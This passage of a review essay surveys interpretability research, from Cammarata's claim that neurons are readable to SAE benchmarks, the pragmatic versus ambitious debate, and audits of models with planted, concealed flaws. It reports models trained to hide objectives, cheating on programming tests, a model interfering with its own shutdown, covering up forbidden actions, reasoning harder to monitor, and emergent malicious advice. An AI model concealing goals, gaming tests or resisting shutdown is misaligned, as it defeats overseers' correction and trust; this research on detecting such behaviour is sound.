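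Nick Cammarata, who wrote *Zoom In* with Olah and colleagues and now works at Goodfire, argued in October 2026 that the field had taken a wrong turn. His *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which he calls an informal essay and a working hypothesis, proposes that a network's own neurons are building blocks that people can understand. If so, researchers can study them directly instead of training a second network to untangle the first.

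Part of Cammarata's argument concerns the circuit that introduced many researchers to superposition. In 2019, he and Olah found a car feature in InceptionV1 that seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car feature in a combination of neurons, and that later neurons could read it back out. Cammarata now says that nothing reads that combination. He also says that this was the only such circuit he ever saw and that, to his knowledge, nobody has published another.

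*推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), a Chinese account of the essay, reports that Cammarata's team traced and ablated the circuit. They concluded that the "dog" neurons seem to detect symmetrical objects that face the camera, such as the front of a car or a dog looking at the photographer. The neurons had looked like dog detectors because researchers generated images to activate them as strongly as possible, and the training set contained so many more dogs than cars that this method kept producing dogs.

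The cat and car neuron has a similar explanation. According to 高, Cammarata's team constrained the generated images to activate the neuron more like real photographs do, and looked at what suppressed it as well as what excited it. Pointed fox faces, flames, car fronts and the jets from a fireboat activated it, while round faces, balls and wheels inhibited it. The team concluded that it detects a V shape.

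Of the two reinterpretations, the claim that nothing reads the car back out is stronger evidence, because it is causal and others can check it by intervening on the circuit. The label "V shape" fits a list of images, but a sufficiently abstract label can fit almost any list. The label would be more convincing if the neuron also responded to V shapes that nobody had considered when choosing it, such as an open pair of scissors.

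Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with the same size and training data, but with architectural improvements that developers had introduced since 2014 to help deep layers learn. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the original's last layer, while he judged 99% to 100% of those in the new version's last layer easily interpretable. This suggests that the original layer's lack of interpretable neurons was not an unavoidable result of having too few neurons. It doesn't show that the original network was interpretable, because the new one is a different network.

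He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, which is a better test of superposition. If lack of space makes a network use the same neuron for unrelated things, the smallest versions should have done this most. Cammarata reports that they instead had neurons for broader categories. A small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, where a large network had separate neurons for particular kinds. Anthropic's toy network couldn't merge features this way because they were unrelated and didn't fall into broader categories. Both results could therefore be right. Which one is the better guide to language models depends on how much of what they learn falls into natural groups.

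### The audit of a language model

The older evidence from language models was discouraging. When Anthropic researchers rated neurons in a small model in 2023, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. In Cammarata's own project at OpenAI the same year, about 1.7% of neurons counted as interpretable, even by the project's most generous measure.

His new figures come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion weights. Neurons in models like this one multiply two weighted sums of their inputs:

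activation = g(gate sum) × (second sum)

The result can be strongly positive or strongly negative, often for different kinds of input, so Cammarata counts each "pole" of a neuron separately. He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%.

He explains many of the offshoots by what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron comes to respond to something related to what it first detected, then to something related to that addition. One neuron started by detecting the letters "iy". During training it came to respond to "diy" as well, and later to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the responses to "iy" and "do it yourself" would think the neuron combined two unrelated things.

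The weakness of this idea is that a patient enough reader can connect almost anything to anything else. Another of the essay's examples is a neuron that begins with fields of yellow rapeseed and ends up responding to dogs and broccoli. An ordinary reader would call it polysemantic. The idea is testable because the steps should appear in order during training, and Cammarata says he has watched neurons grow this way. When he retrained the original InceptionV1 and followed its least legible neurons, they began responding to things related to what they already responded to, rather than to arbitrary things.

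Cammarata asks people to treat the 90% as a rough guide, and he included a number mainly because early readers wanted one. The figure depends on how far down the list of weak activations an auditor looks and on what the auditor counts as one thing. For example, a neuron for the Titanic is also weakly active in stories of other voyages and in text about steam engines. Some of its activations seemed unrelated but came just before the word "boat", which the team's tool missed because it looked only at earlier text.

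### Pruning and prediction

In November Goodfire published a more technical companion to the essay. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a component called a router sends each token to a few of many small groups of neurons, called experts.

Tigges and colleagues first tested how many neurons matter on a given token. In each layer, they kept the 320 most strongly activated of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They then traced what activates each neuron and how later parts of the network use its output. Most neurons had a single role, or one role that mattered far more than the rest, although the researchers say some are genuinely polysemantic.

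Finally, AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron, and the researchers tested how well it predicted the neuron's activity. A model that read the description could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. When the researchers disabled a neuron and substituted the activations that its description predicted, they undid 73% of the damage that such a substitution could repair. This substitution test covered only the neuron's strong activations. Agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

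The last two results are more impressive. Distinguishing relevant passages from random ones is fairly easy, since a description of a "Colorado" neuron only has to get the topic roughly right. A harder test would use passages on similar topics, such as Utah.

The pruning result says little about meaning. It shows that a small share of the neurons does most of the work on each token, but each of those neurons could still do unrelated work on different tokens. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, also questions how far the result extends beyond one model. This study fixed the permitted rise in loss at the same 2.9% and measured how many neurons 23 open models needed. In Gemma 3, Google's family of open models, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that the number it needed for each token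 rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number rose in the other three families too:

| Model family | Sizes compared | Growth in weights | Growth in neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 100-fold | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 23-fold | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 7-fold | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 4-fold | 1.4-fold |

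In every family, the number of neurons grew more slowly than the model. Still, nobody could read 286,000 descriptions to find out why a model chose one word. Explaining a particular behaviour may take far fewer, because many neurons presumably deal with grammar and other things the researcher isn't asking about. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons are as sparse a set of units as SAE features, and built a method for tracing circuits directly through neurons.

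inneratom-ai raises two further problems. One expert in the Goodfire model handles every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. Once it is included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. The router may also flatter the neurons. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked selective about which tokens activated them, but they looked almost as selective when an ordinary clustering program sorted the tokens into groups. Much of the tidiness in those models therefore came from sorting the tokens. The same may not be true of the Goodfire model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

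### What counts as one job

A neuron can seem to have one clear role or a mix of unrelated ones, depending on whether researchers examine its output or its inputs. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that helps the model produce "John" in response to a question about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and a question about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron's inputs mix computer security with the Bible, but its output contributes to "John" in both cases.

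Shone and Dunlap judged neurons by what they add to the model's output, and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This result supports Cammarata from outside his company, but the standard is more lenient than asking what a neuron responds to, since the "John" neuron passes it. Looking at the output may be right for learning how a neuron affects an answer, but anyone who wants to use a neuron as an alarm needs to know everything that activates it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, the same researchers found that neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

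The choice of text also affects how easy a neuron seems to interpret. Researchers usually name a neuron after the passages that activate it most in the text they searched. If that text never mentions the Titanic, the top passages for the Titanic neuron might be about steam engines, and a reasonable researcher would name it differently. Shone and Dunlap list this among the reasons researchers originally gave up on neurons, citing work from 2021 in which explanations changed with the dataset.

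testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, argues that this matters most for safety. People want to look inside models partly to anticipate behaviour in situations that nobody has tested, so descriptions that work on ordinary text are not enough. The post suggests trying them on nonsense, on rare tokens that make models behave oddly, on attempts to get round a model's safeguards, and on prompts with an invented pattern that the model has to learn as it reads. It also proposes a sensible minimum standard, which is that a description should help to predict the model's behaviour better than simply reading the prompt does.

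### Naming the parts and understanding the whole

The essay attracted extravagant praise, and some of the objections are to the praise. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Potts, himself a defender of ambitious interpretability research, considers the essay little more than a hunch that doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the work interesting but not a significant change to the big picture. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026), he also thinks it stretches the word "readable" too far.

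Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of a leading model, and objected that the essay overstates the field's progress. According to WATTBA's *Onderzoeker zegt*, his reason is that researchers have to understand how neurons work together, as well as what each one does.

Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, because they measure different things. Nikankin and colleagues could state the simple rules that Llama3-8B's arithmetic neurons follow, but could only roughly predict from them which problems the model would get wrong. If this is true even of subtraction, researchers who had labeled every part of a model would still have a lot of work to do.

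Neurons also make up only part of the network, because attention heads have no neurons of this kind. In Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, expects researchers to need a different tool for each part of a model. He thinks MLPs are already fairly easy to work with. For other parts, Goodfire has tried units made of several directions, such as a "rabbit" feature in a vision model with one place for the ears and another for the face. The right unit may therefore vary within a single network.

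Cammarata accepts much of this. He says he is not announcing a full solution, that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter, and that his view of the field's future is speculative. According to WATTBA, he estimates that one person would need 100,000 years to understand a leading model piece by piece, though he expects AI agents to speed this up considerably. Goodfire has a commercial interest in the answer. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed buying the company or working with it, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. This commercial interest is a reason to want outside replications, which the release of open-weight models makes possible.

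### An experiment to separate the two accounts

The two accounts differ most clearly on why things share a neuron. Under superposition, as Cammarata describes it, a network could combine its features in many almost equally good ways, so the combinations it ends up with are close to accidental. If recursive generalization is the cause, the things that share a neuron are related, and the combinations should be far from random.

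Researchers could test this by training the same language model several times from different random seeds. For each neuron that appears to have more than one function, they would record which kinds of text it responds to and use ablation to check that the model relies on it for each kind. They would then look for similar neurons in the other copies. Suppose one copy has a neuron that responds to both "diy" and "do it yourself". If the two phrases share a neuron in most of the other copies, the grouping probably reflects something the network learned about the phrases. If "diy" shares a neuron with tax law in one copy and with volcanoes in the next, superposition is the better explanation.

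People or models would still have to judge which combinations make sense, and do so blind. The researchers could mix real pairs of texts from one neuron with false pairs from two different neurons, and ask judges to rate how closely each pair is related. If the judges found a connection in 90% of the real pairs and 80% of the false ones, a figure like Cammarata's would reflect the judges' ingenuity more than the network. The researchers could also check saved copies of the model from earlier in training, because "diy" should appear before "do it yourself".

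Repeating the experiment with smaller models would show what happens when a network has less space. Cammarata's account predicts broader categories in the small models, while superposition predicts more combinations of unrelated features. inneratom-ai plans a labelling study of the 90% claim, which would test how tidy the neurons are but not necessarily why. The answer could also differ between common and rare features. A network might group related features wherever it can and still combine rare, unrelated ones where the risk of confusion is low. Those rare features would be the hardest to find in ordinary text, and a safety evaluator might care about them most.

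## Should interpretability be judged by performance on tasks?

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so it is hard to say whether neurons or the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) are closer to them. It is easier to test whether SAEs help people do anything useful. Machine learning researchers usually judge a new method this way, by whether it beats older ones on a shared test. In 2020, Olah and colleagues argued against this standard for interpretability and proposed judging claims about circuits by whether they are true. In early 2025, several teams applied this standard to SAEs, and much simpler methods usually did better.

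### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs were worth the effort they and many others had put in. They reasoned that if SAEs would one day help with a task as hard as detecting whether a model is faking good behaviour, SAEs should already make something new possible. They chose the task of recognising when a user wants help with something harmful, which can be described without mentioning interpretability. The detectors used the activations of Gemma 2 9B, Google's open-weight model.

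To make the task difficult, the team added jailbreaks, text that tricks a model into ignoring its safeguards, to some of the harmful requests. They also put harmful-looking text into harmless requests, such as a request to count the words in that text. They trained the detectors on 4,046 examples, then tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with kinds of jailbreak and harmless request that had not appeared in training.

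The team expected SAEs to have an advantage on the unfamiliar examples. An ordinary linear probe can use every activation, including ones that happen to go with harm only in the training data. A probe that uses just a few meaningful features has fewer chances to learn such accidents. To compare the two, the team used a measure called AUROC:

AUROC = probability that a random harmful request gets a higher score than a random harmless one

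A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The linear probe scored 1.0 on its training examples and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. The best single SAE feature did not separate even the training examples well. A probe with about 20 SAE features did, but it performed distinctly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar examples, where it was expected to do better. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

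One cause is that SAEs lose information. When the team trained linear probes on activations that an SAE had reconstructed, the AUROC fell by only 0.002 on new examples of familiar kinds, but by 0.048 on examples of unfamiliar kinds. Another possible cause is that the model has no simple concept of harmful intent, in which case even a perfect SAE would not find one. The team could not tell how much each cause contributed. The result is good evidence that SAEs are unsuitable for this task, but weaker evidence that they describe the model badly.

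SAEs did help the team check its data. In an early version of the test, one of the most successful features seemed to detect question marks, which worked because all the questions were among the harmless examples. The team removed this clue, which had probably been helping the linear probe too. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, got similar results without an SAE, by looking at the texts that most strongly activated an ordinary probe. They also found that SAEs occasionally did best on a particular dataset, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods brought no consistent improvement.

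*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* draws the general lesson that, without measurable improvement on a useful task, it is unclear whether researchers are getting better at understanding models. Smith and colleagues suggested that the field had invested too much in SAEs. They cut back their own research on SAEs but kept them as a tool.

### Steering towards a concept

*AxBench* (2025) compares ways of getting a model to bring a chosen concept, such as baseball, into its answers. The easiest is to ask for it in the prompt. With an SAE, a researcher finds a feature for baseball and holds its strength at some high value α while the model writes. If d is the feature's direction and f is the strength it would otherwise have, the change is

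new activations = activations + (α − f)d

Another language model then gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

score = 3 ÷ (1/fluency + 1/instruction + 1/concept)

or zero if any rating is zero. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 3 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5, while 2, 2 and 0 give 0. A method therefore can't win by pushing so hard towards baseball that the model ignores the question.

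On *AxBench*, prompting was much more effective than the alternatives, and SAEs did worse than even simple baselines. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that the comparison was partly unfair. Developers train language models to follow prompts, which gives prompting an advantage. *AxBench* also took its feature labels from an online catalogue and used the same steering strength for every feature.

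Jørgensen and Hansen instead matched features to the tags that people give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They kept features that seemed able to affect the model's output and tried each one at 20 strengths. SAEs then came close to LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small number of extra weights, but still did worse than prompting.

So the poor result came partly from choosing the wrong features, or the wrong strength for them. But this method needs labelled examples, and much of the appeal of SAEs is that they find features without them. It also keeps only the 50 best matches between features and tags, so it may not cover the particular concept someone needs to steer towards. An SAE may also be unnecessary, since Shone and Dunlap found in November 2026 that steering with a model's own neurons works about as well as trained methods.

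### Benchmarks for interpretability methods

Arithmetic tests come with an answer key, which nobody has for the inside of a language model. Benchmark designers have found several substitutes.

One way to judge an interpretability method is to test whether its explanations predict the effects of interventions. MIB, the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, does this for circuits. A separate part takes a step from a known algorithm, such as carrying a 1 in addition, and checks whether a method can find where the model stores the result. SAE features did no better at this than the model's individual activations. Because someone has to propose the algorithm first, this test gives no credit for discovering a mechanism that nobody had thought of. Many mechanistic studies also look only at the next token, whereas people use models to write long answers.

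SAEBench, also from 2025, scores SAEs on a range of tasks. In one, researchers switch off features to see whether the model loses its knowledge of a subject. SAEBench found that SAEs with better reconstruction and sparsity were not reliably better at practical tasks.

Even a score for how easy features are to understand can mislead. Researchers usually average it over all the features in an SAE, and Smith and colleagues point out that this gives too much weight to features that are hardly ever active. Suppose that an SAE has 100,000 features. Of these, 99,900 each recognise one pair of words, are active once in 100,000 tokens and get a perfect score of 1. The other 100 are active half the time, make no sense to anyone and score 0. The ordinary average is 0.999. On a typical token, however, about one of the clear features is active along with 50 of the obscure ones, so an average weighted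 by activity is

1 ÷ (1 + 50) ≈ 0.02

Smith and colleagues recommend that researchers report both averages.

Researchers can also test interpretability methods on a model they have trained to use a particular algorithm or pursue a secret goal, so that they know what a good method should find. However, algorithms and goals trained in deliberately may be easier to find than those a model learns naturally. The same concern applies to the secret words used to test activation oracles.

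### The pragmatic position

In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had dropped the goal of completely reverse-engineering networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* urges other researchers to do the same, or at least to move in that direction. Neel Nanda, who had led the study of addition modulo 113, co-wrote it. The team recommends choosing a goal that matters for the safety of advanced AI, then finding a proxy task, which is a measurable substitute for a goal nobody can yet measure directly.

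The team bases a large part of its case on its experience with SAEs. It spent much of 2024 trying to reduce their reconstruction error at a given level of sparsity. Perfect reconstruction would have been very valuable, but the team could not say what it gained from a small improvement that still left reconstruction imperfect. It learned far more from tasks like detecting harmful requests.

A proxy task can also test an explanation. In a project that the team supervised on what reasoning training adds to a language model, researchers compared a reasoning model with its base model, the version from before that training. The two differed mostly at the start of certain sentences, such as those that begin with "Wait" and go back over an earlier step. When someone supplied the "Wait", the base model continued fairly well. The researchers guessed that the base model could already go back over a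 step but didn't do so at the right times. To test this, they had the base model write the text and used the reasoning model only to signal when to go back. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance, which would be surprising if the explanation were wrong.

The team also recommends trying simple methods first, including ones that don't look inside the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes interfered with its own shutdown, and the team found the cause by reading the model's written reasoning and changing the prompt. When Anthropic wanted to stop a model from recognising tests, SAEs did no better than a direction derived from a single pair of prompts. The DeepMind researchers no longer think that white-box methods are inherently more rigorous.

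Proxy tasks share the familiar problems of benchmarks. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a sympathetic review, names Goodhart's law as the main risk. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches a model only when it thinks something like "I should lie now". Such a detector could get a perfect score on a benchmark and still miss a model that deceives people more subtly. In one exercise, researchers had to find a goal that others had hidden in a model, but the data they received included obviously suspicious training documents. A good text search could therefore succeed without revealing much about the model. The DeepMind team proposes to keep looking for such flaws and to replace any task that stops tracking the research goal. This seems sensible, but it relies on researchers to notice when their own success on a task doesn't reflect progress toward that goal.

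A reader objected that the most important discoveries rarely start with a plan for how they will be useful. The reader argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their theories would lead to, especially if they had considered only plans that would produce results within ten years. The team accepts that this may be true and wants some of the field to continue undirected research, though its members disagree about how much. But it expects that too many researchers will choose such work because they enjoy it. It suggests that they follow their curiosity for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, and then look for a task that would confirm their findings.

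That advice suits some projects better than others. Two weeks may be enough to find out whether a steering direction works, but it is probably too short to work out what the basic units of a network are. Researchers have changed their minds about that question more than once since 2020.

### The ambitious position

Four days later, Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the goal of understanding networks completely. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025) compares the pragmatic approach to fixing a program by changing likely-looking settings until it works again, with no idea when it might break next. Similarly, a safety method that works for unknown reasons may fail on future models, which will probably be very different from today's. Gao also thinks a detailed account of the mechanism would make it easier to choose between explanations that fit the same behaviour, for example when a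 model may be secretly working against its developers.

Gao agrees that a field needs ways to measure its progress, but thinks that ambitious research already has them. These include tests of a circuit's faithfulness and the kind of substitution test that Tigges and colleagues later used for descriptions of neurons. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest versions of these tests, so researchers use weaker versions and try to make them gradually stricter.

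Gao's main example of progress is that circuits have become smaller. In 2022 researchers explained how a language model handles the task about who gave what to whom. Their circuit had more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels in total, and it left the MLPs unexplained. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Gao acknowledges that the comparison is not quite fair, because the team trained new models from scratch to be easier to interpret. Gao expects the method to extend to existing models, and sees a fully interpretable GPT-1, OpenAI's small language model from 2018, as a possible next step.

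Both sides want measurable results but disagree about what to measure. Google DeepMind says that researchers should not confirm their findings purely in interpretability's own terms. It would count a change in how often a model resorts to blackmail, but give less weight to a feature with a causal effect and a convincing label. Gao's tests mostly measure how well an explanation matches the network. They are more useful to someone who wants a true account of the network, but a team could improve its scores for years without helping anyone make a model safer. A score of zero is also hard to interpret, because it could mean either that the field is at an early stage or that the goal is impossible.

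One critic of Gao's post suspects the latter. To be certain of any answer about a model, a person would have to rule out hidden structure anywhere in the network that might change that answer, and a large model contains more detail than a person can keep in mind. If "full understanding" only means more reliable answers than before, the critic sees little difference between it and the pragmatic approach.

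A supporter replied that if developers penalise a model whenever a detector finds a bad intention, the model may learn to hide its intentions from the detector. The supporter hopes that deeper understanding would be harder to evade and would let developers correct the underlying cause. This is a good reason to want more than a detector, although nobody has yet shown that a complete explanation would remain more reliable under such training.

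### Scores without understanding

In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026), Yogesh argues that the pragmatic approach combines the disadvantages of two others. Researchers who study a model's internals do a lot of extra work, but their results compete with those from simply adjusting the prompt. If the field keeps only the methods that raise scores, it will drop work that taught researchers something but didn't raise them. Yogesh would prefer researchers to say openly whether they are trying to understand a model or improve a score.

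Yogesh's example is the natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in words. Its developers admit they can't tell which part of an activation led to a description, and that a description may include things the activation doesn't contain. Yogesh therefore expects the autoencoder to fail both as an explanation and as a safety tool.

The evidence supports only part of this. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) gave natural language autoencoders to AI agents that had to work out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. These agents did better than those with other tools, and could succeed even without the model's training data, so they were not just searching for suspicious documents. The tool was useful on a demanding task but left the mechanism unexplained. This confirms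 Yogesh's point that a tool can succeed at one without the other, but it counts against the claim that such tools fail at both.

In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) try to make usefulness one standard for interpretability research, but not the only one. They call research actionable if it leads people to decisions outside interpretability that they would not otherwise have made. They judge research by how concrete its proposed action is and how well that action has been tested. A statement that findings "could inform safety research" does badly on both counts. Work in which researchers found new concepts in a chess program and taught them to human players does well.

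Orgad and colleagues have some evidence that the field falls short. At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submitted papers had at least one reviewer who complained that the work was not actionable enough. Orgad and colleagues blame incentives, because researchers can publish a new method without showing that it is useful, while reviewers may dismiss an application as mere engineering. They want researchers to compare their methods with prompting and fine-tuning, repeat the results in different settings, and check that changing a model doesn't damage its other abilities. They also say that exploratory work remains essential, and that some of it has led to practical methods years later.

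Orgad and colleagues add that practical success is evidence that a finding is true, because one that works outside the laboratory is less likely to be an artifact of the analysis. This is often right, but Makelov and colleagues described a counterexample, dormant pathways, which can let an edit succeed even when the explanation behind it is false.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team had long been the best-known supporter of the ambitious programme. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Lindsey wrote that the team's main aim had been to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts work together. Over the previous year, the team had moved substantially towards research that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It was also trying new ways to describe how models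 think, at different levels of abstraction.

One reason is that testers may soon learn less from what models write. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The team therefore wants monitors that read activations directly. Investigators also want to know what Claude and other AI systems were "thinking" when they attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions, which Lindsey considers a natural question for interpretability. The team also hopes to predict how training will affect a model's alignment.

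These reasons concern what safety work now needs, but Google DeepMind also changed course because it was disappointed with the ambitious programme. The two teams also work differently. According to Google DeepMind, Lindsey's group likes to explore a strange behaviour freely and finds measurable tasks useful mainly as a final check. Anthropic's team also continues to do basic research on how models think and generalise, so it has not made a benchmark its only guide.

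Weeks before Anthropic's announcement, Cammarata argued that researchers had a far better chance of understanding networks than he had feared, because they could study neurons directly. If he is right, the disappointing results of 2025 count much more against SAEs than against the hope of explaining networks completely.

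## Which approach finds problems that developers need to know about?

Researchers can compare methods for finding a model's problems before release by giving a model a flaw on purpose and seeing whether investigators who don't know the flaw can discover it. In the broadest comparison of this kind, behavioural methods did best. But behavioural results are harder to trust when a model can detect that it is being tested, and examining the model's internals has added most in those cases.

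### Models with planted flaws

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran an early contest in 2025. They trained a language model to exploit errors in the scoring of its answers, then trained it further to conceal this objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three of them found it, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) note in *AuditBench*. The successful teams had the model's weights and training data, and between them they used sparse autoencoders (SAEs), behavioural tests and searches of the data. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts, did not find the objective.

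The apparent advantage of white-box access may have come from having the training data rather than the weights. The fourth team had neither, and a text search could have turned up the suspicious documents in the data. To separate the two advantages, the organisers would have needed one team with only the weights and another with only the data.

People can't repeat an audit once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, with 14 different flaws. One flaw was giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers while treating everyone else normally. Another was making up references when asked for sources on AI safety.

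Sheshadri and colleagues planted each flaw by training some models on conversations in which an assistant showed it, and others on 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then trained every model not to reveal its flaw, using one of two methods. The milder method only gave the model examples of answers that concealed the flaw, while the stronger one also penalised answers that revealed it. With 14 flaws, two ways of planting them and two ways of training models to conceal them, there were 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

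The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the model under investigation and usually had one extra tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses about the flaw, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated this 16 times for every model and tool.

Four of the extra tools were black-box. Text completion let the agent give the model plain text to continue, outside the usual chat format. User sampling had the model write the user's next message instead of its own. Prefilling let the agent choose the first words of the model's answer. The fourth tool gave the agent transcripts of test conversations that Petri, a separate auditing program, had already held with the model.

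| Tools available to the agent | Success rate over all 56 models |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Text completion, user sampling or prefilling, used directly | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Petri's transcripts | 30.9% |
| Prefilling, with a second model writing the prompts | 51.6% |
| User sampling, with a second model writing the prompts | 53.2% |
| Text completion, with a second model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
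| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

None of the black-box tools raised the agent's overall success rate on its own. The agent never tried text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. When it had Petri's transcripts, it relied on them too much and explored less. But text completion, user sampling and prefilling became the best tools available when a second AI model wrote a varied set of prompts and returned all the results.

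The five white-box tools were SAEs, activation oracles, two kinds of steering, and the logit lens, which shows what token the model would predict if it stopped at a middle layer. Their effect depended on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the model. On models trained on documents with the milder secrecy training, white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on the matching models trained on conversations. On models with the stronger secrecy training, they lowered the rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

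Steering towards honesty did worst because the steered models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on these false leads.

SAEs helped in some cases. One of the planted flaws was scepticism about AI regulation, which appeared only when the conversation turned to particular laws. On one version of the model with this flaw, the agent found it in 1 of 16 runs by chatting. With an SAE, the agent saw features for AI governance and criticism of government, asked about AI policy, and succeeded in 8 runs. But it succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles, and in 15 with text completion and a second model's help.

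These results are good evidence about the tools as Sheshadri and colleagues set them up, but weaker evidence about black-box and white-box access in general. The best black-box tools used a second model that could try many prompts and take hints from the agent, whereas the SAEs, oracles and logit lens read activations from a fixed set of 50 generic prompts. If none of those prompts related to a flaw, the activations may have contained no sign of it. Favouritism towards Anthropic's researchers is a likely example, and no white-box tool helped the agent find it.

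The agent also overlooked evidence it already had. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the known tests. An SAE found features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and did not discover the cheating. A more capable investigator might have followed the clue. Sheshadri and colleagues found the same problem with behavioural evidence. For example, when transcripts showed a model growing steadily more enthusiastic, the agent mistook this for flattery.

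Success also meant less than it would in a real audit because wrong guesses did not lower the score. An agent could succeed with one correct guess out of ten, but a developer who received all ten would still have to work out which one was right.

The hardest models were those that had learned from conversations and had the stronger secrecy training. The average success rate on them was 22.2%, and no tool improved on chatting by more than 2.1 points. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that naturally occurring flaws could be even harder to find, because they may leave less obvious traces than planted ones.

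White-box methods have done better in some other audits, including the one with natural language autoencoders. In another, which Sheshadri and colleagues cite, an agent that compared a model's activations before and after extra training identified the subject of the training much more accurately than agents that could only use prompts. In a different exercise, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

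### When an internal signal came first

Developers usually keep earlier copies of a model, so they can look for internal changes as well as bad behaviour. OpenAI did this in a study of emergent misalignment, where training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as computer code with security holes, can make it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on incorrect advice about car maintenance, then asked it for ways to make money quickly. Its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

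Wang and colleagues measured misalignment by asking each model 44 questions and having another model grade the answers. The score was the share of answers that showed malicious intent towards people or promoted something illegal or unethical.

They then looked for the cause with an SAE that had 2.1 million features. For each feature they calculated

change = average activation after the extra training − average activation before it

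and kept the 1,000 or so that had increased most. They steered the model with each of these to see which ones affected its behaviour, and ended up with ten. The one that best controlled misalignment was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and subtracting it made the misaligned models behave better. Among the models they examined, the change in this one feature perfectly separated the misaligned ones from the rest.

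Their explanation is that GPT-4o learned to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text. A malicious character is likely to write insecure code, so training on insecure code strengthens that character and makes the model more likely to show the rest of its behaviour. Independent support comes from some of OpenAI's reasoning models, which sometimes referred to a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning after similar training.

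Wang and colleagues also varied the share of bad examples in a training set of 6,000. The internal signal appeared well before the bad behaviour did:

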